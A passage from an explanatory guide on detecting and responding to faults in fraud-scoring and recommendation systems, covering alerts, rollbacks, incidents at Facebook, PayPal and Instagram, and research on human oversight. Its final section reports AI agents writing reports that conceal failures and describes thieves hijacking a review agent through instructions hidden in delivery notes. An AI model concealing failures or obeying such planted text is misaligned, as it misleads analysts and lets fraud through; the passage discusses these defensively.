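Reviewers would normally find about 11 a week. A weekly alert set at 18 or more would fire by chance about twice a year. If the true rate doubles, the alert has an 85% chance of firing in the first full week. A second alert, set at seven or more in one day, would give a false alarm about once in two years and would almost certainly catch a tenfold rise on the first day.

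An increase may also mean that reviewers have become stricter. To detect this in AI models that grade other AI models, Li has the current grader regularly re-mark a fixed set of examples that people have already labelled. A change in the product can't affect those examples, so if their marks change, the grader must have changed. The method correctly identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs where Li replaced the grading model with another version, and in 110 of 120 runs where Li gave the grader stricter instructions.

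A video site could mix 50 old clips into its reviewers' queue each week. Reviewers remember clips, so the site would need to replace some of them regularly.

The seventh step matters most for an alert like this one, which may not go off for months. That could mean that the site is safe, that reviewers have stopped checking, or that the model no longer puts violent clips in the high-risk group. If the true rate were unchanged, the chance of finding no assaults in a week would be about one in 70,000, so the team should also set an alert for weeks when reviewers find none. It can also occasionally add known assault clips to the sample to check that reviewers mark them and that the message reaches the manager on duty.

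## Intervening when something goes wrong

An alert does nothing for customers until someone acts on it, and the system keeps making decisions in the meantime. The damage is roughly

harmful decisions = harmful decisions per minute × (minutes to detect + minutes to diagnose + minutes to act).

### One minute or thirty

Suppose the payment company that handles 50,000 payments an hour releases a faulty model, and refusals jump from 2% to 20%. That makes 9,000 extra refusals an hour, or 150 a minute. The on-call analyst gets everything back to normal in half an hour.

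| Step | Minutes | Extra refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Software detects the jump and alerts her | 5 | 750 |
| She gets to her computer | 5 | 750 |
| She finds the cause | 15 | 2,250 |
| She restores the old model | 5 | 750 |
| Total | 30 | 4,500 |

Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response times of five minutes for services that the public uses and 30 minutes for less urgent systems. With a 30-minute response, the total would be 8,250.

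An automatic limit can act much sooner. The company could have software count refusals every minute and, if they exceed 10% of payments, ask buyers for a code instead of refusing them. Only about 150 extra customers would be refused in the first minute. Over the other 29 minutes, about 4,350 would have to enter a code, which is a nuisance but still lets them complete the purchase.

The automatic action has to be safe even if the software has misread the situation. Refusals can jump because the model is wrongly blocking genuine customers, but they also jump when thieves try thousands of stolen cards, and automatically approving payments in response would let the thieves in. Asking for the cardholder's code works in both cases, because genuine customers can enter it and most thieves can't.

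A faster response hardly helps when the fault is small. If refusals rise by only 0.1 percentage points, or 50 an hour, the 10% limit has no effect. The cumulative-sum rule takes about ten hours to detect the rise, by which time the system has refused 500 extra payments. The analyst's half-hour response adds 25 more.

### The fault that Facebook couldn't find

Diagnosis can take much longer than 15 minutes. In October 2021, Facebook engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. The AI Incident Database's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) reproduces The Verge's article on what followed, which draws on an internal report The Verge obtained.

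Facebook's ranking system was supposed to demote posts from accounts that outside fact-checkers had repeatedly flagged for misinformation. Instead, it distributed those posts widely, and views of them rose by up to 30% worldwide. Engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks, then returned repeatedly until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. The investigation found that the system had also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The bug dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021.

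Meta, Facebook's parent company, confirmed the fault but disputed its importance. Its spokesman Joe Osborne said the company had "detected inconsistencies in downranking on five separate occasions", which coincided with small, temporary increases in internal measures. He said the bug had no meaningful long-term effect on those measures and didn't apply to content that qualified for deletion. The Jakarta Post's *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook* (2022) also reports that he said the bug affected very few views because most posts aren't eligible for demotion.

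The internal report, by contrast, said that as many as half of all News Feed views had been open to potential "integrity risks". Both statements could be true if half of all views passed through the faulty step but only a few of them showed a post that Facebook should have demoted. If such posts normally made up 0.2% of views, for example, a 30% rise would take them to 0.26%. The published figures are percentages without totals, so outsiders can't tell how many people saw the posts.

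Either way, the engineers detected the problem, but the harm went on for about five months because they hadn't found the cause. Facebook already knew which accounts were repeat offenders, so it could have reduced the harm by directly capping the reach of their posts while the search continued. The Verge's article mentions no such stopgap. The quiet periods could also mislead, since a team that sees a surge fade for no known reason may think the problem has gone away.

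### Acting before the cause is known

Mace (2020) argues in *Generic mitigations* that every online service should have one or two all-purpose emergency measures ready. The publisher, O'Reilly, describes these as steps that responders can take before they fully understand the cause. If the analyst in the example above had restored the old model as soon as she reached her computer, she would have saved 15 minutes and avoided refusing 2,250 customers.

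Flavio Copes' *Mitigate and roll back safely*, a lesson for programmers, recommends taking the smallest action that reduces the harm and is easy to undo, while preserving the evidence needed for diagnosis. Interventions in a fraud system or a recommender range roughly from narrow to broad.

#### Changing an action threshold

If a fault has pushed all the scores up a little, raising the blocking threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 can bring refusals back to normal within seconds. It also lets some fraud through, and it's useless if the scores no longer rank payments correctly.

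Widening the criteria for suspicious payments can block more customers. Russian banks blocked two to three million cards and accounts in less than three weeks of January 2026, according to Holod's *Миллионам россиян заблокировали счета или карты с начала года* (2026), which relays a report in the newspaper Kommersant. Kommersant attributed the increase to wider criteria. The previous year's average was about 330,000 a month, but that figure counts blocked transactions rather than cards and accounts, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Many customers didn't know why their bank had blocked them, which made it harder to get the block lifted.

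#### Disabling one rule or data source

An analyst can switch off a single bad rule without changing anything else, but thieves can then again use the method the rule was written to stop.

Switching off a data source is harder, because the model still needs a value as input. If customers' ages disappear from the data, the team could substitute a typical age, such as 40, for everyone. That is safe only if the team has already tested how the model behaves when every customer appears to be that age.

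#### Capping volume

A cap limits how much the system can do before a person reviews it. Besides the earlier caps on blocked payments and on a clip's reach, a company could cap the total that one business can collect in a day. Anything over the cap waits or goes to another system. But a busy day can exceed a cap just as a fault can, so a cap set in March may hold up honest payments in December.

#### Returning to the previous model

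When a system fails, the most recent change is the first thing to check. The European Central Bank's main payment system failed on 29 June 2026 and again on 6 July, and the bank blamed both failures on a recent software update, according to PYMNTS's *Europe's Central Bank Suffers 2 Payments Outages in 1 Week* (2026).

A rollback, which returns the system to its previous version, undoes only what came with the update. It wouldn't have helped Facebook, whose bug was more than two years old. The team has to restore the old thresholds along with the old model, because a score of 0.90 may mean something different in each model. The old model also won't recognise the latest kinds of fraud.

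A rollback also leaves bad data in place. Elon Musk has said that the social network X was double-counting the time people spent watching videos on iPhones. As Playtech's *Musk își cere scuze pentru videoclipurile proaste care au invadat rețeaua* explains, a four-second pause on a video would have counted as eight, making videos seem more engaging than they were. Correcting the counter fixes only new records, and any model trained on the doubled ones would still favour video until X retrained it. Musk didn't say when the error began, so outsiders can't tell how much of the data it affected.

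#### Switching to the fallback

The fallback, such as a short list of fixed rules, makes more mistakes than the main model but keeps payments moving. It has to be built in advance, with enough computing power to handle all the traffic. Mace warns in an O'Reilly article that inventing a reduced service during an emergency always goes wrong.

The fallback also has to be different enough from the main system to survive the same fault. A second copy of the fraud model protects against a broken computer, but both copies will fail if they receive the same faulty update.

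#### Stopping

Shutting the system down stops its good decisions as well as its bad ones. For a fraud system, "stop" is also ambiguous, because the shop still has to approve or refuse every incoming payment.

### Approving everything or refusing everything

Suppose the fraud model and its fallback are both down and one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. As before, each fraud costs $100 and each false decline costs $15. In an hour with 50,000 payments, approving everything lets through 50 frauds and costs $5,000, while refusing everything declines 49,950 legitimate payments and costs about $749,000.

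Approving payments during the failure is about 150 times cheaper than refusing them, but only while thieves don't know about the failure. Refusing becomes cheaper once about 13% of payments are fraudulent. Thieves could reach that level with about 7,400 extra attempts an hour, or two a second, which a simple program can make. The company should therefore keep quiet about the failure, approve only small payments, and limit how many it accepts from each card or device. If the order is for a phone, the shop can accept it and delay the shipment.

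A bank can rarely recover a large transfer to a new payee, so it should hold these payments until the model is running again, unless the law requires an immediate answer.

#### PayPal in August 2025

PayPal often takes money from customers' bank accounts by direct debit, and it normally filters out suspicious debits before they reach the banks. In August 2025, the filter failed and unchecked debits went through. Within days, the banks responded by blocking all PayPal payments.

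The newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung put the blocked payments at about €10 billion, according to the BBC's *European banks hit by rogue PayPal payments worth 'billions'*. That figure may be too high, since a banking source in a Reuters report gave a range from hundreds of millions of euros to billions (Business Recorder, *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns*).

KPMG's *Zahlungsdienstleister-Störung* (2026), a report by the consultancy's German firm, evidently describes the same incident, though it doesn't name PayPal. It says the filters were off from Friday evening to Monday morning and some single debits were for several hundred million euros. The banks' software looked for unusual behaviour by individual customers but had no adequate alert for a sudden jump in volume from one company, and most banks don't review alerts at weekends. At the invented payment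 company, a fault that wrongly refused 150 customers a minute would affect 540,000 payments over a 60-hour weekend.

PayPal blamed a "human programming error" in an update, according to heise online's *Paypal disruptions*. PayPal was better placed to know the cause than KPMG, which found no sign of human error.

The banks' block protected their customers from bad debits but also stopped legitimate ones. PayPal handles almost 30% of German online sales, according to a retail institute cited in heise online's *Paypal payment blocks have a lasting effect*. The retailer Otto suspended PayPal payments, and the company that processes payments for Germany's savings banks checked some payments by hand to avoid charging people twice. More than a week later, PayPal was still telling some customers that their accounts were short of money. It said that less than 5% of its roughly 30 million German users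 were affected, which could mean nearly 1.5 million people. Each received a €10 credit, and heise online calculates that the credits alone may have cost up to €15 million.

A complete block was a reasonable first step, given debits of hundreds of millions of euros and no way of knowing how many others were false. It would have been better to hold only the large debits and let ordinary purchases through, perhaps up to €200 each. But a bank can do that at short notice only if it has already written and tested the rule.

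### What to show when the recommender fails

On 17 February 2026, a fault in YouTube's recommendation system left people with blank homepages, although the videos were still there, according to Android Central's *YouTube fixes major outage that knocked the platform offline for hours* (2026). TechRadar's *YouTube was down* (2026) reports that the worst of it lasted about 90 minutes. Some people could still watch through their subscriptions, according to FOX 13's *Is YouTube, YouTubeTV down* (2026), but the homepage didn't switch to this fallback automatically.

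A video site has three simple lists that it could show instead of a blank page.

| Fallback | Advantage | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Newest clips from accounts the viewer follows | Doesn't need the ranking model | Empty for new users; favours accounts that post constantly |
| Most popular clips | Works for everyone | Everyone sees the same few clips, so one bad choice reaches millions |
| Cached feed, saved for each viewer while the system was working | Still suits the viewer's tastes | Goes stale; may include clips that moderators have since removed |

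The cached feed is the best choice when the recommender crashes for a few minutes, but after some hours viewers run out of new clips. The Tab's *Yes, it's a glitch* (2026) describes how annoyed TikTok users were in January 2026 when their feeds filled up with videos they had already watched, for reasons TikTok didn't explain. The site also has to check that each cached clip is still allowed before showing it.

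If the recommender is running but promoting harmful clips, recently cached feeds may contain them too. The site then needs a feed saved before the fault began, or one of the other two lists. The popular list is safer if a person has watched every clip on it. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each clip can check 100 in under three and a half hours, so the site could have a new list ready every day.

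### Violent videos on Instagram

In late February 2025, Instagram began filling users' Reels, its short-video feed, with scenes of people being beaten or killed. Some users saw them even with the sensitive-content filter at its strictest setting. CNBC reporters could still find such videos on the night of Wednesday 26 February, according to NBC Connecticut's *Meta says it fixed 'error' after Instagram users report a flood*. The next day, Meta apologised and said it had fixed an error that caused the app to recommend content it shouldn't have.

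Meta disclosed little else. It didn't explain the cause, though a spokesperson said the error was unrelated to the looser moderation rules announced that January (Duffy, 2025, *Meta apologizes, fixes glitch that caused violent video recommendations on Reels*). Some of the videos got millions of views, but Instagram declined to reveal the full scale of the problem, according to PetaPixel's *Meta Apologizes for Recommending Violent Content to Instagram Users* (2025). News reports differ on whether the complaints began on the Tuesday or the Wednesday. Without a start time or a count of views, nobody outside Meta can work out how much harm the error did.

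Meta's regular statistics wouldn't necessarily reveal it either. If views of violent content rose tenfold for one day, the average for a 90-day quarter would go up by only 10%.

Many of the videos carried Instagram's own "sensitive content" label. The software had therefore detected them, and the failure probably came later, at the step that should have kept labelled videos out of people's recommendations. If so, a simple alert could have caught it by counting every recommended view of a labelled video in real time, without sampling or reviewers.

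Some effects of the error outlasted Meta's fix. A student who ran more than 40 pages of graphic videos told CBS News that months-old posts went viral on 26 February, and he estimated that he gained about 200,000 followers that day. The fix didn't undo those follows, so the new followers could still see his posts. The day's viewing records may also have misled the recommender, because people who are shocked by a video can watch it much as they would one they enjoy. After such an error, the site should exclude those records from training and ask people whether they still want to follow the accounts they added that day.

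### Who may intervene

An intervention can be automatic if the trigger is clear, the action is easy to undo, and a false alarm does little harm. Other interventions need a person, and the company should decide in advance who that is. At the invented payment company, 150 customers lose their purchase for each minute spent looking for someone with authority.

| Intervention | Who may order it |
|---|---|
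| Use the fallback when the model doesn't answer in time | Software |
| Ask for codes when refusals pass the limit | Software |
| Halt a staged release when a guardrail fails | Software |
| Disable a new rule or restore the previous model | The person on call, alone |
| Raise the blocking threshold or approve payments without a score | The person on call and a second person |
| Refuse all payments or take down the feed | A named manager or deputy; the person on call if neither answers within ten minutes |

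The person on call can restore the previous model without anyone else's approval because the company has already approved that model. Loosening the fraud controls requires two people because thieves have a strong incentive to bribe an employee to do it. Refusing all payments does the most immediate damage, so a manager should decide whether to do it, but a manager's absence shouldn't prolong an emergency.

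Google advises that everything a service depends on should have a "big red button" for emergencies. The button is of little use if the person on call has to write new code or find a password before using it. She also needs to know that nobody will punish her for a false alarm, or she'll wait until she's certain something is wrong.

### Rehearsing

A written plan can give a wrong idea of how long each step takes. Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* mentions one of the company's exercises, the Wheel of Misfortune, in which engineers talk through a past failure as if it were happening now. A fraud team can do the same with the weekend at PayPal. The exercise could start at 9 p.m. on Friday, with one company's debits tripled and the manager not answering the phone. The team would learn whether anyone else knows how to set a cap.

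Talking through a rollback doesn't test the software, so once a month, at a quiet hour, the team should also restore the previous model for a small share of live payments, time each step and switch back. If the full procedure takes 55 minutes instead of the expected 30, the company learns before an emergency that the delay would affect 3,750 more customers.

The company can test the fallback continuously by always sending it a random 1% of payments. That is about 360,000 payments a month, enough to measure how often the fallback refuses people and how much fraud it misses. In exchange, the company has to accept more mistakes on those payments than the main model would make.

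After any intervention, real or rehearsed, the team needs a way to tell whether it worked. For example, the analyst might decide to switch to the fallback if refusals don't fall below 3% within ten minutes of restoring the old model. Without such a test, she may spend an hour waiting on a remedy that isn't working.

### What to change afterwards

An incident review should begin with a timeline of when the fault started, when the first metric changed, when the alert arrived and when someone acted. The longest gap is usually the best first place to look for improvements. In the half-hour example, it was the 15 minutes of diagnosis. If the analyst spent most of that time finding out that a new model had gone live, the company can list recent releases in every alert.

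If customers noticed the fault before the company did, an alert is missing. Musk acknowledged a bug in X after users had complained for weeks that they were seeing fewer posts from people they followed, according to Mint's *Elon Musk admits a 'significant bug'*. A daily chart of the share of posts from followed accounts would probably have shown the fall. The banks in the PayPal case needed an alert for the volume of debits from each company, with someone on duty at weekends to receive it. But a team that adds an alert after every incident will eventually have too many, so it should test each new alert on replayed quiet periods, as it does the rest, and remove any that the new one makes redundant.

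After a fault, the team should also change which payments it samples for review. In the half-hour example, the system refused about 5,000 payments, of which some 500 would have been refused on any other day. Checking a random 200 of the 5,000 would give a rough idea of how many of the buyers were honest. The team should also mark all 5,000 in its records, because the next model trained on them may otherwise learn to treat honest payments as fraud. If the fault mainly affected one group, such as customers from one country, the regular audit should include more of that group's payments from then on.

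Automatic limits are the hardest to revise, because the incident that prompted the review is only one case. A 10% limit on refusals would have stopped the jump to 20% within a minute. But if refusals had risen to 8% and stayed there for three hours, the limit would not have triggered, and the system would have refused 9,000 extra customers, twice as many as during the jump to 20%. Lowering the limit to 6% would cover that case. The team can replay the past year to see how often the lower limit would have triggered on ordinary busy days, and decide whether those customers could have tolerated entering a code.

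## How well people can keep watch

An alert or an emergency plan works only if someone notices the problem and responds well. Psychologists have studied people in that role since the 1940s, but experiments with working fraud analysts are rare, so most of the evidence comes from laboratories and other jobs.

### Attention that fades

In the 1940s Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a clock-like dial and report its occasional double steps. After the first half hour they missed more of the double steps. A phone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their results reduced or removed the decline, but urging them to pay attention had no effect.

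*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the research since then, shows results from three laboratories in which a signal came about every two minutes. In one, the share of signals people detected fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it started at around 70% and ended just above 50%, after 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other.

Researchers still disagree about why people miss more signals the longer they keep watch. People may become less able to tell a signal from background, they may want more evidence before they report one, or their minds may wander. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, an experiment with 99 young adults, found evidence of all three. Breaks probably help most with mind wandering, while people who have become reluctant to report need to be told which signals they missed.

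Reviewers who check random samples face this problem most directly because they see so few violations. On the invented video site, they find about 1.6 assaults a day among 2,000 high-risk views. If the share they notice fell from 85% to 75% during a shift, the measured rate would drop by 12% even if nothing on the site had changed. Violations are far rarer in their work than signals were in the laboratories, so the real decline could be larger or smaller.

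Watching a dashboard for hours would be much like watching Mackworth's dial, which is another reason to rely on automatic alerts.

### Following the system's answer

Over-reliance, or automation bias, means accepting a system's answer without checking it enough. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor, describes a test in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, regardless of experience. The briefing also reports that Spanish police followed a domestic violence risk tool in 95% of cases, but that figure is harder to interpret because the tool may usually have been right.

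The best evidence on fraud comes from Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. They worked with an online retailer whose system scores payments from 0 to 1,000, approves most of those below 500 and refuses those above 617. Analysts review the payments in between, about 15% of which are fraudulent. Three of these analysts judged 500 past payments under each of several conditions.

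| What the analysts saw | Average time | Fraud caught | Honest payments refused | Sent to a senior analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 79 seconds | 49% | 19% | 5.9% |
| Details and score | 51 seconds | 49% | 12% | 2.2% |
| Details, score and an explanation | 58–67 seconds | 38–41% | 8–12% | 2.6–3.2% |

The score made the analysts faster and spared some honest customers, but they caught no more fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model may rely on the same signals as the analysts. If so, an analyst's agreement with the score adds little independent evidence that it is right. Some of the extra speed may also have come from practice, since the analysts always worked without the score first.

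The explanations listed the six features that had moved the score most. They slowed the analysts down without improving their decisions. Analysts seemed to catch less fraud with them, but that could be chance. The explanations also made analysts more confident, who were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with one type of explanation. Explanations built from irrelevant details, such as the last two digits of an internet address, led to about the same losses as the real ones.

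An earlier experiment with the same analysts, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), had suggested the opposite. Scores alone made the analysts much less accurate, and adding explanations recovered much of the lost accuracy. But half the payments in that experiment were fraudulent, and it counted every error equally. The later experiment is a better guide to real work because it used the actual fraud rate and weighted errors by their cost.

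Even with the score, the analysts missed about half the fraud. At the costs used earlier ($100 a fraud, $15 a false decline and $3 a review), reviewing 500 such payments would cost about $6,070, including errors. Blocking them all would cost $6,375, and approving them all would cost $7,500. On these figures human review is barely worth paying for, though the costs are invented and these payments are the hardest ones.

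People often can't tell when they have missed something. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people supervise an AI agent that wrote computer code. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects that the automatic checks didn't catch. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it, so time spent was a better warning sign than confidence.

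### Alarms that are usually false

Someone who receives mostly false alarms learns that ignoring them is usually right. Suppose a team gets 32 false alarms a day, as in the earlier example with 500 segments, and one real alarm a week. Only one alarm in 225 is real, so an analyst who dismisses them all without looking is right more than 99% of the time.

*The vigilance decrement* describes a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun that shows how people's expectations affect what they report. Every two seconds, participants saw a row of six discs and had to report when one was slightly larger than the rest. The share of rows with a larger disc ranged from 2% to 36%. When larger discs were rare, people missed more of them but also gave fewer false reports, so they seem to have wanted more evidence before reporting one.

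The experiment used discs rather than fraud alerts, and its participants had not learned to distrust an alarm. An analyst who has come to expect false alarms may still make the same shift and dismiss a real one that looks ordinary, but there is little direct evidence about fraud teams.

When someone misses a critical alert, the European Union briefing recommends asking why the organisation let alerts pile up before asking why the person didn't act. A team can check for this build-up before an accident by recording, for each type of alert, how often it was real and how long people took to respond. If an alert has been real once in its last 50 appearances and responses are getting slower, the team should change the alert's threshold or delete it, because telling people to be more vigilant won't help.

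### Whether oversight works

Given these weaknesses, some critics doubt that human oversight deserves much trust. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2022 article in which Ben Green argues that policies on government algorithms assume people can oversee them. In Green's view, such policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm. Wilson and colleagues also cite a review of more than 100 experiments, in which people working with AI did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combining the two tended to reduce accuracy where the AI was better than the person and improve it otherwise.

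Oversight can also shift blame to the human operator. Madeleine Elish calls this operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash, except that the operator protects the technology and the company behind it rather than the driver. The European Union briefing gives examples of people with a formal duty to check but little real power to do so. In Poland, advisers could override software that sorted job seekers into categories, but some managers discouraged or forbade it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff who were supposed to review automated debt notices had targets for how many they issued, and many passed the notices on without checking them properly.

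Supporters of oversight accept much of this. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control. They argue that overseers need more than the understanding and control described earlier. They also need the right information in time and a way to pass on problems they can't fix, as when someone handling individual cases reports a problem to the engineers. Bengio and colleagues include human oversight among ten principles for managing AI agents.

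The two sides therefore agree that an overseer without time or authority is useless. They differ mainly on what to assume about an untested arrangement. The critics' assumption is safer, because a company that counts on an untested reviewer may release a worse system than it would without one. Testing the reviewer is also fairly cheap, as the example of planted cases below shows.

Most of the experiments concern people who judge individual cases, and some of the objections apply much less to people who watch totals.

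| Objection | Approving individual cases | Watching totals |
|---|---|---|
| Attention fades | Serious when violations are rare | Minor if software raises the alerts |
| People copy the system's answer | Serious, especially under time pressure | Applies if the dashboard relies on the model's own scores, or software explains the alert |
| People ignore false alarms | Applies to queues full of honest customers | Applies fully |
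| The pair does worse than the AI alone | Applies where the AI is more accurate | Mostly doesn't apply, but one bad intervention affects everyone |
| The overseer has no real power | Applies if managers reward speed | Applies if she can't change or stop the system |
| The overseer takes the blame | Applies | Applies |

Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which the European Union briefing quotes, that a person can't check in real time whether a computer is following its rules correctly, so she can only judge at a higher level whether its decisions are acceptable. Bainbridge meant this as a criticism, but it roughly describes the work of watching refusal rates and audit results.

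*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* explains Bainbridge's other warning, which applies fully to people who watch totals. The more an automated system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less ready they are when it fails. An analyst who restores an old model once a year needs the monthly rehearsals described earlier more than one who does it every week.

Watching totals doesn't remove conflicts of interest either. The European Union briefing summarises a study of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some of whom received recommendations from an AI system that either was or wasn't designed to reduce discrimination. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests first. A manager whose bonus depends on viewing time may do the same when a chart shows that crash-diet clips are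 keeping teenagers on the app.

### Risks that overseers add

People often judge the quality of the data from which a recommender learns, so their mistakes can become part of the system. Kennedy and colleagues argue that this makes human oversight a source of risk. They are concerned with cascades, in which small failures reinforce one another until they become a large one. Cascades are hard to detect because each failure looks trivial by itself.

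Suppose reviewers on the invented video site wrongly mark one in ten first-aid clips as violent because they show blood. The site trains its filter on these labels, and the filter starts demoting first-aid clips in general. The clips' share of views falls from 1% to 0.5%. A random sample of 2,000 views now contains about 10 first-aid clips instead of 20, which gives reviewers fewer chances to notice the mistake. The site then trains the next version of the filter on even fewer correct examples.

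Kennedy and colleagues cite the study of hiring and lending for the claim that overseers were right only about half the time. They offer no experiment on recommenders, so nobody knows how often such cascades happen. The mechanism is plausible, though, so as a precaution the site should also audit a sample of demoted clips, chosen regardless of how many views they still get.

They also note that companies focus human attention on high-value accounts. If a famous creator's clips disappear, a person may investigate the same day, while an obscure creator waits for the next audit. If the site retrains its filter on the corrections, the filter will learn mostly from famous creators' problems.

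Fraud teams face the same risk if they count every refused payment as confirmed fraud. In the retailer experiment, only 42% of the payments that analysts refused when they could see the score were fraudulent, so the other 58% would be mislabelled.

### Remedies

#### Planted test cases

Airports insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage at unpredictable moments, then tell the screener whether she caught them. The European Union briefing recommends similar tests for people who oversee automated decisions, although it doesn't measure how much they help. Mackworth found that feedback slows the loss of attention, which supports the recommendation.

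A fraud team can use planted cases to estimate how much each analyst misses. Suppose the payment company adds 200 past payments now known to be fraudulent to one analyst's queue over a month. She releases 24 of them.

1. Her miss rate is 24 / 200, or 12%.
2. The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 200), or about 4.5 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 7.5% and 16.5%.
3. In the same month, she caught 440 real frauds. If those were 88% of the total, there were 440 / 0.88 = 500, and she missed about 60.
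4. With the margin of error, the number she missed is between about 36 and 87.

The test takes about 400 minutes of her time, or nearly one working day a month. The team can also check whether she misses more cases as she tires. If she missed 8 of the 100 cases planted early in her shifts and 16 of the 100 planted late, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in 12 even if tiredness had no effect. Another month of tests, or results from several analysts combined, would give a clearer answer.

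An analyst who refused every payment would score perfectly on this test, so the team also has to plant payments known to be honest. The estimate may still be too favourable because the planted frauds are ones that somebody eventually noticed, and frauds that nobody noticed are probably harder to spot. The planted cases also raise the share of fraud among the roughly 4,600 cases she reviews in the month, at 210 a day, from about 11% to 15%. Baddeley and Colquhoun's result suggests that she will catch a larger share of fraud when it is more common.

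Tests may also keep people alert, but perhaps not for long. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the task right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, it suggests that a few tests every day would work better than a long test every quarter.

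#### Blind second reviews

A blind second review works like the independent double labelling of video views described earlier. If two analysts each miss 12% of frauds and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same fraud only 1.4% of the time. In practice both miss the difficult frauds, so the gain is smaller, and each case costs twice as much to review. A second review is worthwhile for a £9,000 transfer or a small random sample, but not for every flagged low-value purchase.

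A company can make the first review blind too, by hiding the system's score until the analyst has recorded her own view. This guards against copying the score, but without it the retailer's analysts took 28 seconds longer per case and refused more honest customers. At 50,000 cases a day, the extra time would require about 55 more reviewers. Hiding the score on a random 2% of cases would require about one more, and would let the company measure how often analysts disagree with the system without seeing its score.

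#### Rotation and shorter queues

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends rotating overseers to protect their attention. The evidence is stronger for breaks than for rotation. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in detection. Moving from one monotonous queue to another may not have the same effect. Rotation has a separate benefit if it gives people who usually watch totals practice with individual cases.

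People can't check properly when the queue is too long. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline cases and the system's known weaknesses. These were design workshops, so they show how people experienced the work but not how many errors they caught.

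A fraud team can cap the number of cases per person. An analyst with seven hours has two minutes for each of 210 cases, but only 84 seconds each if her manager gives her 300. The Pix simulation described earlier shows that sending fewer cases to review helps when the team is short of staff. Cases above the cap still need an automatic decision, and the company should choose that decision openly instead of leaving analysts to skim.

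#### Checking whether interventions were right

Teams often know how many times people intervened but not whether the interventions helped. Suppose the people on call changed or stopped the system 40 times in a year, and later investigation found a fault in 30 of those cases. Their interventions were right 75% of the time. If the investigation also found 20 faults that nobody acted on, they dealt with only 30 of 50 faults, or 60%. A team that tracks only the share of interventions that were right will encourage people to wait until they are certain.

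A problem may also go away by itself after an intervention. When the risk is low, the team can check for this by leaving a random 5% of payments on the old setting for an hour as a control group, as in a staged release. The team shouldn't do this with assault videos or large transfers, where the comparison would put people at serious risk.

### AI agents as first reviewers

Some companies now want AI agents to look at flagged cases before a person does. An agent can gather the customer's past payments, compare the delivery address with earlier ones, close the case if it looks harmless, and otherwise write a summary for an analyst. Macovei considers this first sorting one of the parts of an analyst's job that automation improves, but gives no measurements.

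How much of an agent's work people must review depends on more than its accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. This is probably because the second system was better at signalling which of its answers were doubtful.

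If those shares applied to the payment company's 50,000 flagged cases a day, people would review either 19,600 or 14,800. At two minutes each, that would take about 93 or 70 reviewers instead of 240. The comparison didn't involve fraud, so a company should measure its own agent before it cuts staff.

#### What an agent may hide

If the agent closes a fraudulent case as harmless, nobody sees the fraud unless the cardholder complains. The agent can also mislead the analyst in the cases it passes on. If its summary mentions that the buyer has shopped there for three years but leaves out that someone changed the password an hour ago, the analyst has little reason to look further. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which agents gave reasons that didn't reflect what drove their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. In the retailer experiment, explanations raised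 analysts' confidence without improving their decisions.

Thieves can also hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in the text it reads, a problem that Bengio and colleagues list among those needing more research. For example, a thief could use an order's delivery notes to tell the agent to mark the case as safe. A human analyst would find the note strange. The company can reduce the risk by keeping customer-written text away from the agent, or by sending any case with unusual text straight to a person.

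Agents that explain alerts pose a similar problem. If an agent reports that refusals jumped because a new model went live at 14:02, the analyst on call may restore the old model without checking whether refusals had started to rise before then. The message should include the chart as well as the list of recent releases, so that she can check the timing in a few seconds. The team can test the agent on past incidents with known causes. In rehearsals, the team can also give people a wrong explanation and see how many notice.

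#### Sampling the agent's work

Analysts should check a random sample of the cases the agent closed, using the original records, not its summaries. Suppose the agent closes 30,000 cases a day and analysts check 300 of them. If they find no errors for ten days, the earlier rule gives an upper limit of about 0.1% for the error rate, or 30 wrongly closed cases a day.

If planted cases show that analysts miss half the frauds in closed cases, much as the retailer's analysts did in their own queue, that limit doubles to 60 cases a day. Later disputes are another check.

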